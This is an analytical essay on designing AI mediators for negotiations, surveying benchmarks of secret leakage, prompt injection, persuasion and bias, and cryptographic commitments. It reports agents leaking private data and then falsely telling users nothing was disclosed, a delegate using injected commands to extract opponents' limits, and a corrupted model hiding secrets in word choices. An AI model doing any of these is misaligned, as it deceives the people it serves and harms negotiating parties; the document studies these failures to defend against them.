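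An AI agent can also reveal information through the requests it sends to outside services. *AgentTell* (2026) tested agents that browse the web for a user and recorded which pages they requested. One agent, running on Claude, opened the help guide for Premium subscribers, which revealed the user's plan to the website, and then assured the user that it had not told the website which plan they had. In 34.5 percent of the 4,663 sessions that leaked something, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal details. A mediator that looked up loan terms for an $80 million purchase during the talks would make the same mistake, and the parties could put little trust in its assurance that it had kept their information confidential.

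A mediator can avoid most of this by collecting all the documents before it starts, taking sealed submissions, and releasing one result to everyone at a time fixed in advance. But the parties then can't learn from each other's reactions, which is much of what happens in ordinary bargaining.

### Whether language models keep secrets

A model that writes freely to both sides can also reveal too much. The best evidence on this comes from tests of delegates. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) introduced SovereignNegotiation-Bench, in which a model negotiates for a simulated person over matters such as refunds, medical bills and rent deposits. The other side follows a fixed program. If the delegate reveals its principal's limit, the program offers exactly that amount and refuses to improve on it, so the test can measure how much the disclosure costs the principal.

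Disclosing a client's limit can wipe out the client's gain from negotiating. A simple rule-based delegate that never disclosed its limit scored 0.70 on a scale where 0 is a deal exactly at the limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful delegate could get. Adding one sentence that stated the limit cut the score to 0.00. Liu then ran 17 open-weight models through 1,435 scenarios each, and they revealed the limit in 2 to 80 percent of them. The lowest figure for a generally competent model, also 2 percent, came from a version of Google's Gemma 4. Even that model told a broadband company that its client would settle for $165 but needed at least $145, and the company paid $145. All but one of the models treated the limit as a rule to follow but not as a secret, revealing it more often than they accepted a deal worse than it.

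Liu tried several remedies on one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of the delegate's duties did not significantly change how often the delegate did its job without a breach. A stricter prompting scheme reduced breaches but also cut the share of negotiations that ended in agreement from 59 to 26 percent. A software check for unauthorised agreements blocked nearly all of them but didn't reduce disclosure, because it didn't examine the messages.

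The scripted opponent is harsher than most real ones, and Liu tested no closed models from the leading companies. Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues (2025) did test such models in *MAGPIE*, though companies have since released stronger ones. They wrote 200 negotiations among three to seven agents, each with secrets that bear on the outcome. In one, several parties plan a power line, and a commissioner must hide that a big new project makes him desperate for a quick agreement. GPT-5, playing the commissioner, tells another party that because of "urgent pressures" they can't stall.

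The agents had up to ten rounds to agree. Juneja and colleagues ran each negotiation twice, once without marking which facts were secret and once with explicit orders not to reveal them. A separate copy of GPT-5 then read the conversation and judged which secrets a reader could infer, fully or in part:

| Model | Secrets leaked without orders (%) | With explicit orders (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1 | 25.0 |
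| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7 | 31.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5 | 32.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4 | 61.4 | 56.0 |

Explicit orders to keep secrets reduced leaks in every model, but not by much. Most of the leaks were hints, and GPT-5 fully revealed only 5.0 percent of its secrets when under orders. GPT-5 was also the judge, so its first place calls for some caution. Keeping secrets didn't lead to agreement either. GPT-4, the model that reached consensus most often, did so in 13.5 percent of negotiations without the orders and 9.2 percent with them.

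A mediator, unlike a delegate, holds several parties' secrets at once. *AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) is the closest test of this. In some of its scenarios, a coordinator collects private information from several people, such as the salary each one expects, and must not pass it on to the others. With no instructions about privacy, eight models leaked between 6 and 20 percent of the private facts. In another set of scenarios, an agent arranged something with a second person on its user's behalf, and the models leaked 21 to 30 percent.

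Wang and Jiang also found that instructing models to replace sensitive facts with approved vague phrases can backfire. Outright disclosures fell sharply, but total leakage rose when agents dealt with someone other than their own user. An agent that would have said nothing about its user's diet now mentioned "some health considerations that affect meal choices". A mediator that tells the buyer "the seller has some flexibility" would be making the same error. For many secrets, the right instruction is not to mention the subject at all.

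Few studies of models as neutral mediators have measured whether the mediator keeps what each party tells it confidential. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) gives the mediator both sides' priorities, but tests whether it calms people down and finds good trades. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) scores satisfaction, consensus and the risk of a lawsuit. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that several people share, lists only four earlier benchmarks of privacy with more than one user, including MAGPIE and AgentSocialBench. Rivals would most want to see an experiment that gives a current model both sides' reservation prices, lets a skilled negotiator question it for an hour, and measures how closely the negotiator can guess the other side's price.

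### Logs and memory

An AI service may keep the text of its conversations, and a mediator's prompt contains both limits in plain words. Anyone who can read the log can read the limits, even if the mediator never discloses them. Many assistants also save notes from one conversation and retrieve them in another. *PrivacyBench* (2025) found that assistants with such a memory leaked secrets in 15.28 percent of interactions even when nobody asked about them. The retrieval step looks for text on a similar topic without checking who may see it. If an investment bank used the same mediator for two sales in the same industry, the mediator's notes on the first seller might help the buyer in the second sale.

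Deleting the parties' secrets after failed talks is difficult, even though keeping nothing is the obvious way to protect them. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of earlier studies, reports that deletion and access controls in shared systems did not always work consistently for different users. It also lists shared caches and models trained on users' data among the ways one department's information reached another.

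If the mediator must remember something between sessions, ordinary software should decide who can read it. In *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization* (2026), a central program called the kernel holds the memories of several AI agents and checks every request to read one. In 450 trials with three models, with all memories marked private, the kernel made none available to the wrong agent. Even an agent that ignores its instructions can't read another agent's private memories without first breaking into the kernel. The kernel therefore gives a stronger kind of protection than any of the prompts that Liu or Wang and Jiang tried.

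### Keeping the secret out of reach

A language model generates text one piece at a time, and the probability of each piece depends on everything in its prompt. If the seller's minimum is in the prompt, every word the model writes to the buyer can depend on it. Adding the instruction "do not reveal the minimum" to the prompt makes a plain disclosure less likely but doesn't remove this dependence. The model might still write more encouragingly to the buyer when the gap between the two sides is small.

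*Who Remembers What?* (2026), on memory that several users share, states that sharing is safe only if private content never reaches a place that other users can read. This gives a precise test for a mediator. If the seller's minimum changes from $80 million to $82 million and the agreed output stays the same, everything the buyer receives, including its timing, should also stay exactly the same. A suitable system design can guarantee this, which instructions to the mediator cannot do.

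One way to keep each party's information confidential is to use a separate copy of the model for each party. The seller's copy reads the seller's documents, asks the seller questions, and fills in a form with fixed fields. The buyer's copy does the same for the buyer. Neither copy receives anything from the other side. Ordinary code reads the two forms, applies the agreed rule, and returns one result from a fixed list. The buyer's copy can then explain that result and answer questions for as long as the buyer likes, because it has no information about the seller except the result. The operator must still protect the computer that runs the system, because processor timing and memory traffic can also leak confidential information.

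Restricting the mediator's output to a fixed list limits how much it can leak. An output with *N* possible values can carry at most log₂ *N* bits, which is one bit for "deal" or "no deal" and seven for a price among 128 values. Free text has no useful limit. A single word chosen from a thousand plausible ones can carry almost ten bits, more than enough to identify the seller's minimum. A developer who had planted a backdoor could use the choice of greeting as a code without readers noticing.

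Separation is harder when the deal has many terms, because someone has to find the trades between them. Erdogan and colleagues found that when delegates exchanged ten kinds of goods instead of two, nine of the ten models did better if they knew each other's exact values. GPT-5.1's share of the possible gain rose from 63.8 to 80.4 percent. But when the exact values went to a mediator that aimed to maximise the total gain, subject to both sides' acceptance, the outcomes were close to the best possible, whereas delegates negotiating directly in the same markets did better with coarser information. It therefore makes sense to give the exact values to the mediator and keep them from the other side's delegate.

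A central model that sees both sides' secrets still needs a restricted output, and restricting only its format may not be enough. Suppose it can choose among 128 prices, 12 payment dates and 8 warranty periods. A corrupted model could use the 96 combinations of date and warranty as a code that narrows the seller's minimum to one or two of its 128 possible values, whatever price it proposed. It is safer for each party's own copy of the model to put a dollar value on every date and warranty, and for ordinary software to pick the package with the largest total gain. The parties can inspect that software, and no model holds both sets of secrets.

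This misses some inventive deals. If the form doesn't mention warehouses, neither copy would find that the buyer needs a warehouse the seller is desperate to get rid of. Human mediators are often valuable because they spot such matches. Parties who want a model to do the same must give it access to both sides' papers, and the secrecy of those papers then depends partly on how the model behaves.

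## Keeping the parties from steering the mediator

Anything in the parties' papers can influence an AI mediator. Much of that influence is proper, since a seller who needs a slow handover should be able to ask for one and get it. But a party can also try to move the price without giving the mediator a good reason, by hiding an instruction in a document (prompt injection), arguing more skilfully than the other side, or lying. Sometimes the mediator favours one party even though nobody has tried to influence it, perhaps because that party's proposal arrived first.

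### Demands and commands

According to *On Task, Off Track* (2026), AI developers want their models to give priority to the system's own instructions, then the user's, then anything in third-party content such as a web page. But according to *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), models cannot reliably distinguish authoritative instructions from untrusted content. An attacker can put an instruction in a message to the model or in a document that the model will read later. A mediator in a company sale would face both kinds of attack, because the parties write to it and give it contracts, accounts and letters from other people.

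Mediation makes it even harder to separate information from instructions. "We will not close before March" is a kind of instruction, and the mediator should respect it. "Propose no more than $81 million" could be an honest statement of the buyer's limit or an attempt to dictate the price. A filter that removed everything resembling a command would also remove many legitimate statements of what the parties want.

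*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) defines resistance to injection by a comparison much like the one with the ideal mediator. An agent carries out a plan step by step, but at any point it may treat a piece of text in its context as a command, carry it out, and then resume the plan. The reference agent is identical, except that it never treats text in its data as a command. By this standard, a mediator resists injection if a document can do no more to it than to the reference agent. The standard doesn't cover lying, because a false figure in the accounts would mislead the reference agent too.

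### Injection in negotiations and markets

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT-led competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI delegates. The delegates all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and each negotiated with every other over a chair, a lease and a job, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations.

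The delegate that claimed the most value used prompt injection. Its messages contained commands that got opposing delegates to reveal their bargaining positions, and it then pressed them whenever they offered less than they had revealed. It ranked in the bottom 4 percent for its opponents' satisfaction, which hurt its overall standing because the competition also scored satisfaction. The best all-round delegate prepared at length before bargaining, and its instructions included safeguards against opponents trying to extract its strategy. It reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed.

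The competition's rules created the penalty for leaving opponents dissatisfied. In a one-off company sale, a buyer who got the price down to $80.5 million would have little reason to care how the seller's delegate rated the conversation.

Newer models have resisted injection better. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated a market in which AI agents shopped for customers and other agents sold for restaurants and contractors. Some businesses put fake awards, invented customer praise, scare stories about competitors or prompt injections in their descriptions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost immune to all of these. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted, though the stronger of two injections had some effect on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two small open-weight models, injection often redirected every payment to the business that used it. The researchers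 wrote these attacks in advance, so we can't infer from Sonnet's result how it would fare against an opponent who kept rewriting the text until something worked.

The thesis *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) contains the closest test of steering a mediator. It describes attacks on models that were writing consensus statements for groups. The attacks aimed to amplify one view, erase another or change the subject. They worked best when agreement and disagreement were finely balanced, and when the attacker wrote in a rational, instruction-like style. They also moved the models more easily towards the positions in conservative, unionist British manifestos than towards those in left-wing, pro-independence ones.

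Both results are bad news for a mediator. A negotiation is finely balanced almost by definition. If both sides would accept any price between $80 million and $95 million, a rigged proposal of $80.5 million looks as legitimate as an honest one. The political result also means that giving both parties the same opportunity to cheat doesn't make a mediator neutral, because the same trick may work better for one of them.

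### Persuasion and false claims

A party can also gain an advantage through good advocacy. Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured the size of this advantage in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed, so that no answer was clearly right. Four models of differing skill wrote 1,200 arguments, and each model argued both sides of every case. Twenty model set-ups then judged random pairings of those arguments.

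If two advocates meet *n* times and win *m*₁ and *m*₂ of those cases, the judge's persuadability for that pair is

*p*₂ = |*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*.

The score is 0 if each advocate wins half the time and 0.5 if one always wins. Every judge was persuadable to some degree. Depending on the judge, the stronger advocate won 58 to 71 percent of the time on average, and between 63 and just over 90 percent when the strongest advocate faced the weakest. Suttle and Lillis found evidence that some models seemed hard to persuade only because they could not tell strong arguments from weak ones, so a low score is not always a good sign.

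These models were deciding legal cases. A mediator does something similar when it reads two sets of arguments about a warranty and has to decide what the warranty is worth, although its proposal isn't binding. The party that can afford the better delegate would probably get a more favorable valuation.

False claims are harder to catch than injections, because a lie about a rival bid contains no instruction for a filter to find. AI delegates can be expected to lie, since *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) found that models misreported their preferences thoroughly when the rules rewarded it. For group facilitation, Forethought suggests that open submissions, which people can search for abuse, may be enough. When submissions are secret, Forethought instead suggests services that confirm a confidential fact without revealing it. For example, a bank could certify that the buyer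 has financing for at least $80 million.

### Bias that nobody intended

Skill also matters when delegates simply haggle. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models bargain over electronics, vehicles and property. To isolate the effect of unequal skill, they compared 39 negotiations in which every pairing under study had reached a deal. The average price was about $1.42 million when DeepSeek-R1 played both sides, and about $1.22 million, or 14 percent lower, when the much weaker GPT-3.5 sold to DeepSeek-R1. Three weaker sellers earned 9.5 percent less on average, while weaker buyers paid only about 2 percent more.

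Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes the sellers' loss as up to 14 percent of profit, but the percentages are falls in the sale price. The fall in profit, after subtracting the cost of the goods, must have been larger. A mediator that applies a formula to sealed figures would remove most of this advantage because there would be no haggling, but one that reads the delegates' arguments would bring some of it back.

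In the Microsoft market, the biggest advantage came from replying first. Shopping agents chose the first proposal they received 60 to 100 percent of the time and almost never the third. Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted manipulation, took the first proposal every time in some conditions. A mediator can remove the advantage of replying first by collecting sealed submissions and opening them together, but it must still read one before the other. Reading order seems to matter less than speed, at least for stronger models. When the search results listed three identical businesses, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each position about equally often. But Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, chose the third listed 57 percent of the time for restaurants and 67 percent for contractors.

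Formatting and language also affect models' decisions. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), people preferred the version of a text that used markdown, a simple code for headings and lists, 57 percent of the time, while four of the five models tested preferred it 73 to 97 percent of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step reduced this bias but did not remove it. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) had models play a game in which one side proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or refuses. The models accepted offers less often in Gujarati and Punjabi than in English, and made lower opening offers in Punjabi. Rewording their instructions did not change the pattern. This would be a serious flaw in a mediator for a treaty between countries with different languages.

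A model may even favour a party because of that party's role in the dispute. *DRAssist* (2025) found that every model it tested on domain-name disputes leaned towards the complainant.

There is little direct evidence on whether AI mediators are neutral. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* acknowledges that bias would keep a model from being a neutral facilitator, but treats this as an ethical concern rather than something to measure. *SoCRATES* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI mediators on conflicts acted out by other AI agents, does not test procedural fairness. Forethought thinks that verifiably neutral AI arbitration would need a level of fairness that nobody can achieve today.

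### Swapping the parties

The parties can measure a mediator's neutrality by changing something that should not matter and seeing whether the proposal changes. They can do this before the talks, using invented sales in which they know the true limits.

Suppose a firm called Alder sells to a firm called Birch, with the usual limits of $80 million and $95 million. Alder's papers come first in the prompt. In one variation, the testers put Birch's papers first. In another, the firms exchange roles. Birch becomes the seller with the $80 million floor, Alder becomes the buyer with the $95 million limit, and the seller's papers still come first. Each firm keeps its own name, language and writing style. A neutral mediator that splits the gain equally should propose $87.5 million every time. If the mediator has a bias worth $1.5 million, the proposals show where it lies:

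| The mediator favours | Original ($m) | Papers reversed ($m) | Roles exchanged ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Whoever comes first | 89 | 86 | 89 |
| Sellers | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Alder | 89 | 89 | 86 |

The bias towards sellers produces the same price in all three columns, so testers who checked only for changes in price would miss it. They can detect it only because they know that the fair price is $87.5 million.

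One pair of runs is not enough, because a model's proposals vary even when nothing has changed. If they typically vary by $2 million, the difference between two runs varies by about $2.8 million. Averaging the difference over 100 pairs reduces the uncertainty to about $0.28 million, so a $3 million difference would be unmistakable.

In the real negotiation, the mediator can run both orders and propose the average. With the order bias in the table, that gives ½(89 + 86) = 87.5. The mediator should release only the average, because releasing both prices would reveal more to the parties. Averaging doesn't correct a bias towards sellers or towards Alder, and it doesn't work for yes-or-no questions. For those, the usual approach is to accept an answer only if it stays the same when the order is swapped. In *Judging the Judges*, this rule lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points on a set of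 questions with one clearly better answer, because it rejected correct verdicts.

Reversing the order of the papers won't reliably expose prompt injection either. A hidden instruction to lower the price moves with the document that contains it, so it can produce $80.5 million in both orders. The test would also miss a bias a developer had planted behind a secret trigger, unless one of the test documents contained the trigger.

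### Limiting what a submission can control

Giving each party its own copy of the model, with ordinary code between the copies, protects the result as well as the secrets. If the seller hides an instruction in its papers, only the seller's copy reads it, and that copy can only fill in the seller's form. The injection therefore gains the seller nothing it couldn't get by misreporting figures on the form itself, and even the ideal mediator cannot prevent such misreporting.

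This protection weakens when one side has to read the other's documents. To value the company, the buyer's copy must read the seller's accounts and contracts, and an instruction hidden in them could raise the figure it enters for the buyer. The buyer's staff should check the form before submitting it. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested a system that similarly divided the work, with separate modules to talk to each party, infer what that party wants, and write a report for a human to review. In the one scenario tested, the inference module estimated people's preferences with 36 percent less error than human mediators did. This is encouraging about accuracy, but the study did not test the system under attack.

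CaMeL, a 2025 design for AI agents, keeps untrusted text from choosing an agent's actions. The agent's plan is a short program in a restricted form of Python, fixed before the agent reads any untrusted text. Ordinary software runs the program and checks each action against rules about where its data came from. In a mediator, such a rule could let anything derived from the seller's papers reach the buyer only through the agreed form. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that this design handles new kinds of injection better than filters that search for suspicious phrases. But it points out that several features of Python make it hard to prove in advance where information can flow.

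A more basic limit for a mediator is that CaMeL controls which steps the system takes but doesn't stop untrusted text from affecting the values that pass through them. If a document leads the model to value a $1 million warranty at $5 million, the price calculation will use the wrong figure.

The thesis on consensus statements combined a separate model to detect injections, a structured format for people's opinions, and extra training. Together, these defences greatly reduced successful steering and outperformed the best existing alternatives. However, according to the thesis, better detectors may lead to more sophisticated attacks. Forethought proposes that an AI arbitrator should also impose a small penalty for likely manipulation. This raises the cost *C* of an attack, but not enough to deter a buyer with $7 million to gain, and a false alarm would punish an honest party.

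### Requiring several models to agree

The parties could give the same papers to three models from different developers and use the middle price. If two models propose $87.2 million and $87.9 million, and an injection pushes the third down to $80.5 million, the middle price is still $87.2 million. The attacker has to sway two models. If a given text has a 10 percent chance of swaying each one, and those chances are independent, it sways at least two with probability

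3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

But if the same text works on all the models or on none, the probability stays at 10 percent. Models learn from much of the same human writing, so their weaknesses are unlikely to be independent.

Their biases certainly can coincide. *BayesJudge* (2026) asked three models to compare pairs of summaries in both orders. Leaving out ties, these are the comparisons in which the models did not pick the same summary both times:

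| Model | Inconsistent comparisons | Chose the first shown both times | Chose the second shown both times | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 329 | 27 | 273 | 29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 142 | 38 | 68 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 908 | 1 | 794 | 113 |

All three leaned towards the second summary, two of them strongly. A majority vote among them would often preserve that bias and would make it look like a consensus.

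The parties could be stricter and accept a proposal only when all the models come within, say, $1 million of one another. An attacker would then have to sway all three models to rig the price but only one to block a deal, which suits a rival who joined the talks to learn secrets or waste time. Each extra model that reads both sides' papers is also another place they could leak from. Using several models is probably still worthwhile in a large sale, mainly because a sharp disagreement between them is a sign that a human should look at the documents.

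### Why a good average is not enough

Suppose tests show that a mediator resists 99 percent of injection attempts. That would be an excellent result if attackers submitted attempts at random. A buyer with $7 million to gain would instead write 500 variants, try them on its own copy of the model, and submit one that worked. If each variant has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one works is

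1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

The buyer's *p* in the inequality *pG* > *C* is therefore close to 1 if what worked at home also works in the real talks.

An opponent can also choose its advocate. In tests by Suttle and Lillis, a DeepSeek chat model sided with the stronger advocate about 70 percent of the time on average, but about 90 percent in the most unequal pairing. A rich company facing a poor one would hire the best advocate available, so the 90 percent figure is the relevant one for the poor company.

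A security guarantee has to hold for the worst text a party could submit, and testing cannot establish that for a language model that reads free text. The parties can still limit the damage, for example by agreeing that ordinary code sets the price at the midpoint of their sealed limits and that the model's reading of the documents can move it by at most $1 million. The most successful injection then gains the buyer $1 million instead of $7 million. The $1 million cap also applies to honest evidence. If the accounts reveal a $4 million debt that neither side had allowed for, the mediator can account for only part of it, and the parties have to negotiate the rest themselves.

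## Cryptographic commitments to offers, rules and records

A rule that sets the price from the parties' sealed limits protects the parties only if the limits stay secret and nobody can change the rule after seeing them. Cryptographic commitments help with both. A seller who commits to a message publishes a value that fixes the message without revealing it. To open the commitment later, the seller publishes the message and a random number it had kept secret, and anyone can check that together they produce the published value.

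### Hiding and binding

A commitment can be written as *c* = Commit(*m*, *r*), where *m* is the message and *r* is a random number. Ferreira and Weinberg (2020), in *Credible, Truthful, and Two-Round (Optimal) Auctions via Cryptographic Commitments*, require it to be hiding and binding. Hiding means that someone who sees only *c* learns nothing about *m*, and binding means that the commitment's maker cannot find a different message *m*′ and a number *r*′ that also produce *c*.

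No commitment scheme can guarantee both binding and hiding against an opponent with unlimited computing power. Suppose the seller's commitment *c* could have come from a minimum price of $80 million with one random number or $90 million with another. A seller with unlimited computing power can find the second number and open *c* as $90 million, so *c* isn't binding. If only $80 million could have produced *c*, a buyer with unlimited computing power can try every price with every random number until one pair gives *c*, so *c* isn't hiding.

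Designers of a commitment scheme choose whether hiding or binding will depend on a calculation being too hard to carry out. Ferreira and Weinberg choose perfect hiding and let binding depend on the calculation. That suits a negotiation, because a limit may have to stay secret for decades, while binding matters only until the seller opens the commitment. With perfect hiding, someone who copies the commitment today will learn nothing from it, however fast computers become.

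### Sealing an $80 million minimum

A plain hash of "80,000,000" would be binding but not hiding, since the buyer could hash every likely price until one matched. If the seller puts 256 random bits in front of the price before hashing, the buyer would have to try about 10⁷⁷ random numbers for each price, which is infeasible. The seller should also include its own name in the hashed text. Otherwise the buyer could present the seller's commitment as its own, wait for the seller to open it, and open it the same way.

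A Pedersen commitment does the same job but also lets people calculate with the hidden numbers. Its formula is

*c* = *g*^*m* · *h*^*r*,

where *g* and *h* are public numbers and only the remainder after division by a large prime counts. For a toy version, take the prime 23, *g* = 2 and *h* = 3, and count prices in tens of millions. The seller's minimum is 8, and its random number is 3. Then 2⁸ leaves a remainder of 3, 3³ leaves 4, and the commitment is 3 × 4 = 12. But a minimum of 9 with the random number 7 also gives 12 (the remainders are 6 and 2), so a buyer who sees 12 cannot tell which minimum is inside.

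In the toy version, the seller can find that 7 by trying a few numbers, and so could cheat. With a prime hundreds of digits long, nobody knows a practical way to find such a number without knowing which power of *g* equals *h*. Ferreira and Weinberg therefore have the receiver of the commitment, here the buyer, choose *h*. A large quantum computer could probably find that power, which would break the binding but not the hiding.

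Multiplying two Pedersen commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their hidden numbers. This is useful, but it also permits the attack in which the buyer bids $81 million without knowing the seller's $80 million. If the unit is a million dollars, the buyer multiplies the seller's commitment by *g*, which raises the hidden number by one. Once the seller has opened the original commitment, the buyer can open the new one. A scheme that prevents this is called non-malleable. Ferreira and Weinberg build one by combining Pedersen commitments with digital signatures.

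Dividing one commitment by another gives a commitment to the difference between the two committed numbers. A mediator who knows that the buyer's limit is 95 and the seller's is 80 can therefore prove that a deal is possible without revealing either limit. The mediator commits separately to each binary digit of the difference, 15, and gives a zero-knowledge proof that each digit is 0 or 1 and that together they make up the difference. The proof would fail for a negative difference, because modular arithmetic turns −15 into a number far too large for the few digits allowed.

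In *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure*, Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) have a seller commit to every binary digit of a secret price from the start, so the seller can prove things about the price without a mediator. They recall that Goethe gave his lawyer a secret minimum price for the rights to a poem, but the lawyer leaked it to the publisher, who could then bid exactly that much.

Suppose the company's seller commits to its minimum of 80 (in millions of dollars), which is 1010000 in binary, and the buyer then names 75. If the buyer had named 80 or more, the seller would have had to open the commitment and sell at 80. Instead, the seller has to prove that its minimum is at least 76, or 1001100. One number is at least as large as another if, for every 1 in the second, the first has a 1 either in the same place or further left where the second has a 0. Here, 76 has a 1 in the first,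 fourth and fifth places. The first place is covered because 80 also has a 1 there, and the other two are covered because 80 has a 1 in the third place, where 76 has a 0. For each of the three places, the seller proves that at least one of the digits that could meet the condition is a 1, without showing which. The buyer learns only that the minimum is above $75 million. Canetti and colleagues say the calculations are light enough for the parties' smartwatches.

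### What to commit to, and when

Each party should send a commitment to its opening position directly to the other party, and send the position and the random number to the mediator. The mediator checks that the position matches the commitment. If the buyer later bribes an administrator and learns the seller's $80 million figure, it can no longer change its report from $95 million to $81 million. It can still reject the proposal and negotiate directly with the seller, so the leaked figure is still somewhat useful.

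The operator should publish hashes of the mediator's rules, prompt and model weights before it knows who the parties are. A plain hash is enough if the parties may read the rules and prompt, because these don't need to be hidden. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) warns that a mediator who vouches for the settings of an AI agent's model could take a bribe to misreport them, and no single party would have evidence of it. A published hash of the weights helps to supply that evidence, but someone must still check that the committed model produced the proposal, for instance by re-running it.

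Re-running a model requires knowing its random seed, the number that determines its random choices as it writes. The operator must not choose the seed alone. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) points out that an operator can keep running a program until it gives the result they want, and that a computer can try thousands or millions of outcomes within minutes. If the mediator's proposals typically vary by $2 million around $87.5 million, an operator could run it 1,000 times and pick the highest proposal, which would be about $94 million. The buyer would still accept that, and it would be a genuine output of the agreed model.

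The parties can prevent this by choosing the seed together. Suppose it is a number from 0 to 99. The seller commits to 37 and the buyer to 85, and then both open. They add the numbers and keep the last two digits, which gives 22. The result is random as long as at least one of them chose at random. Without commitments, whoever spoke second could pick any seed it liked. The parties should also commit to their papers before they open the seed. Otherwise, a buyer who knew the seed could test hundreds of wordings on its own copy of the model and submit the one that worked best.

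A transcript needs protection because, as Kroll and colleagues note, a log is an ordinary file that an intruder or the operator can rewrite. The operator can commit to each message as it arrives, hash that commitment together with the previous hash, and send the newest hash to everyone. Changing a message would then change every later hash, and the parties would notice. Because each message has its own commitment, a party can open one for a court without revealing the other messages. The operator should send the hashes at fixed times, so that their timing doesn't reveal how often the other side has written. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* proposes something similar for surveillance, with judges, police and technology companies publishing commitments to actions that must temporarily stay secret. In both cases the record covers only what someone entered in it, so it could miss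 a telephone call between the buyer and the operator.

*AESP* (Wang, 2026) describes a protocol that lets AI agents negotiate and pay within limits their owners set. When two agents agree, the software hashes the last offer with SHA-256, a standard hash function. This agreement hash fixes the terms, but the formula adds no random number, so the hash might not hide the terms if somebody published it, for example to prove that a deal existed.

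If a competitor knows an offer's format and everything in it except the price, closing date and warranty period, they may be able to guess the rest. With prices up to $200 million in steps of $1,000, closing dates within one year, and ten possible warranty periods, there are 200,000 × 365 × 10 = 730 million combinations, which one graphics card can hash in under a minute. Wang doesn't specify the offer's fields, so an offer would be safe only if it happened to contain something unguessable. AESP encrypts the messages that carry the hash, so the weakness matters only if the hash is published. Adding 256 random bits to the offer before hashing it would remove the weakness.

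AESP's separate payment record includes a random number and both agents' signatures. The signatures show that the agents agreed to the terms, but anyone checking that the signatures belong to particular terms needs the whole record, so a public check would reveal those terms.

### A mediator that profits from breaking its own rules

In a mediation, each party usually sees only its own messages and the result. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) studies what a profit-seeking auctioneer can do when bidders have the same limited view. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A winner who bid $100 and is charged $99 cannot tell whether anyone bid $99. The charge has an "innocent explanation", so the auctioneer can safely invent the second bid. One auctioneer in Connecticut admitted charging a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot,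 even when the next bid was much lower.

Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer does best by following the rules, even when it could break them in ways that no single bidder would detect. In their model, a sealed auction in which the winner pays its own bid is credible because the auctioneer gains nothing by inventing other bids. An auction with rising bids is also credible, because a fake bid might drive away the last real bidder. They prove that no revenue-maximising auction in which only the winner pays can at once be credible, finish in one sealed round and make honesty every bidder's best policy. Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, find that the sealed auction in which the winner pays its own bid stops being credible if the seller has private information about its own cost, as the owner of a company usually does.

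The midpoint rule isn't credible either. Suppose the operator takes the seller's bribe and proposes $93 million. The buyer, who reported $95 million, would conclude that the operator had followed the rule and the seller had reported $91 million. If the bribe came from one of the seller's advisers without the seller's knowledge, the seller would also conclude that the operator had followed the rule, and that the buyer had reported $106 million. Akbarpour and Li also describe a middleman who quotes the buyer a higher price than the seller asked and keeps the difference.

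Pedersen commitments can expose both tricks. If the seller's random number is *r* and the buyer's is *t*, the product of their commitments is

(*g*^80 · *h*^*r*) × (*g*^95 · *h*^*t*) = *g*^175 · *h*^(*r* + *t*).

The mediator announces the price, $87.5 million, and the sum *r* + *t*. Each party doubles the price to get 175 and checks that the product of the two commitments equals *g*^175 *h*^(*r* + *t*). To announce $93 million instead, the mediator would have to break the binding property of the commitments by finding a number *s* for which the same product equals *g*^186 *h*^*s*. The check reveals nothing new to the parties, since each can already calculate the other's report from a midpoint price. It works only if the parties exchanged their commitments directly and nobody, including the operator, knows which power of *g* equals *h*.

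With several bidders, a dishonest seller or operator can also invent a bidder. Ferreira and Weinberg's auction makes this harder by having all bidders commit before anyone opens a bid. But whoever controls a fake bid can still decide whether to open it after seeing the real bids. Suppose a single real buyer is equally likely to value the item at $1 million or $2 million. An honest auctioneer who sets a minimum price of $1 million earns $1 million. A dishonest one also commits to a fake bid of $2 million. If the real bid is $2 million, the auctioneer opens the fake and charges $2 million. If the real bid is $1 million, the auctioneer leaves the fake unopened, which counts as a bid of zero, and charges $1 million, for average earnings of $1.5 million across the two cases.

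Ferreira and Weinberg propose fining anyone who doesn't open a commitment and paying the fine to the winner. With a $1 million fine, the auctioneer nets nothing when it hides the fake bid, so its average falls back to $1 million and it gains nothing from the fake bid.
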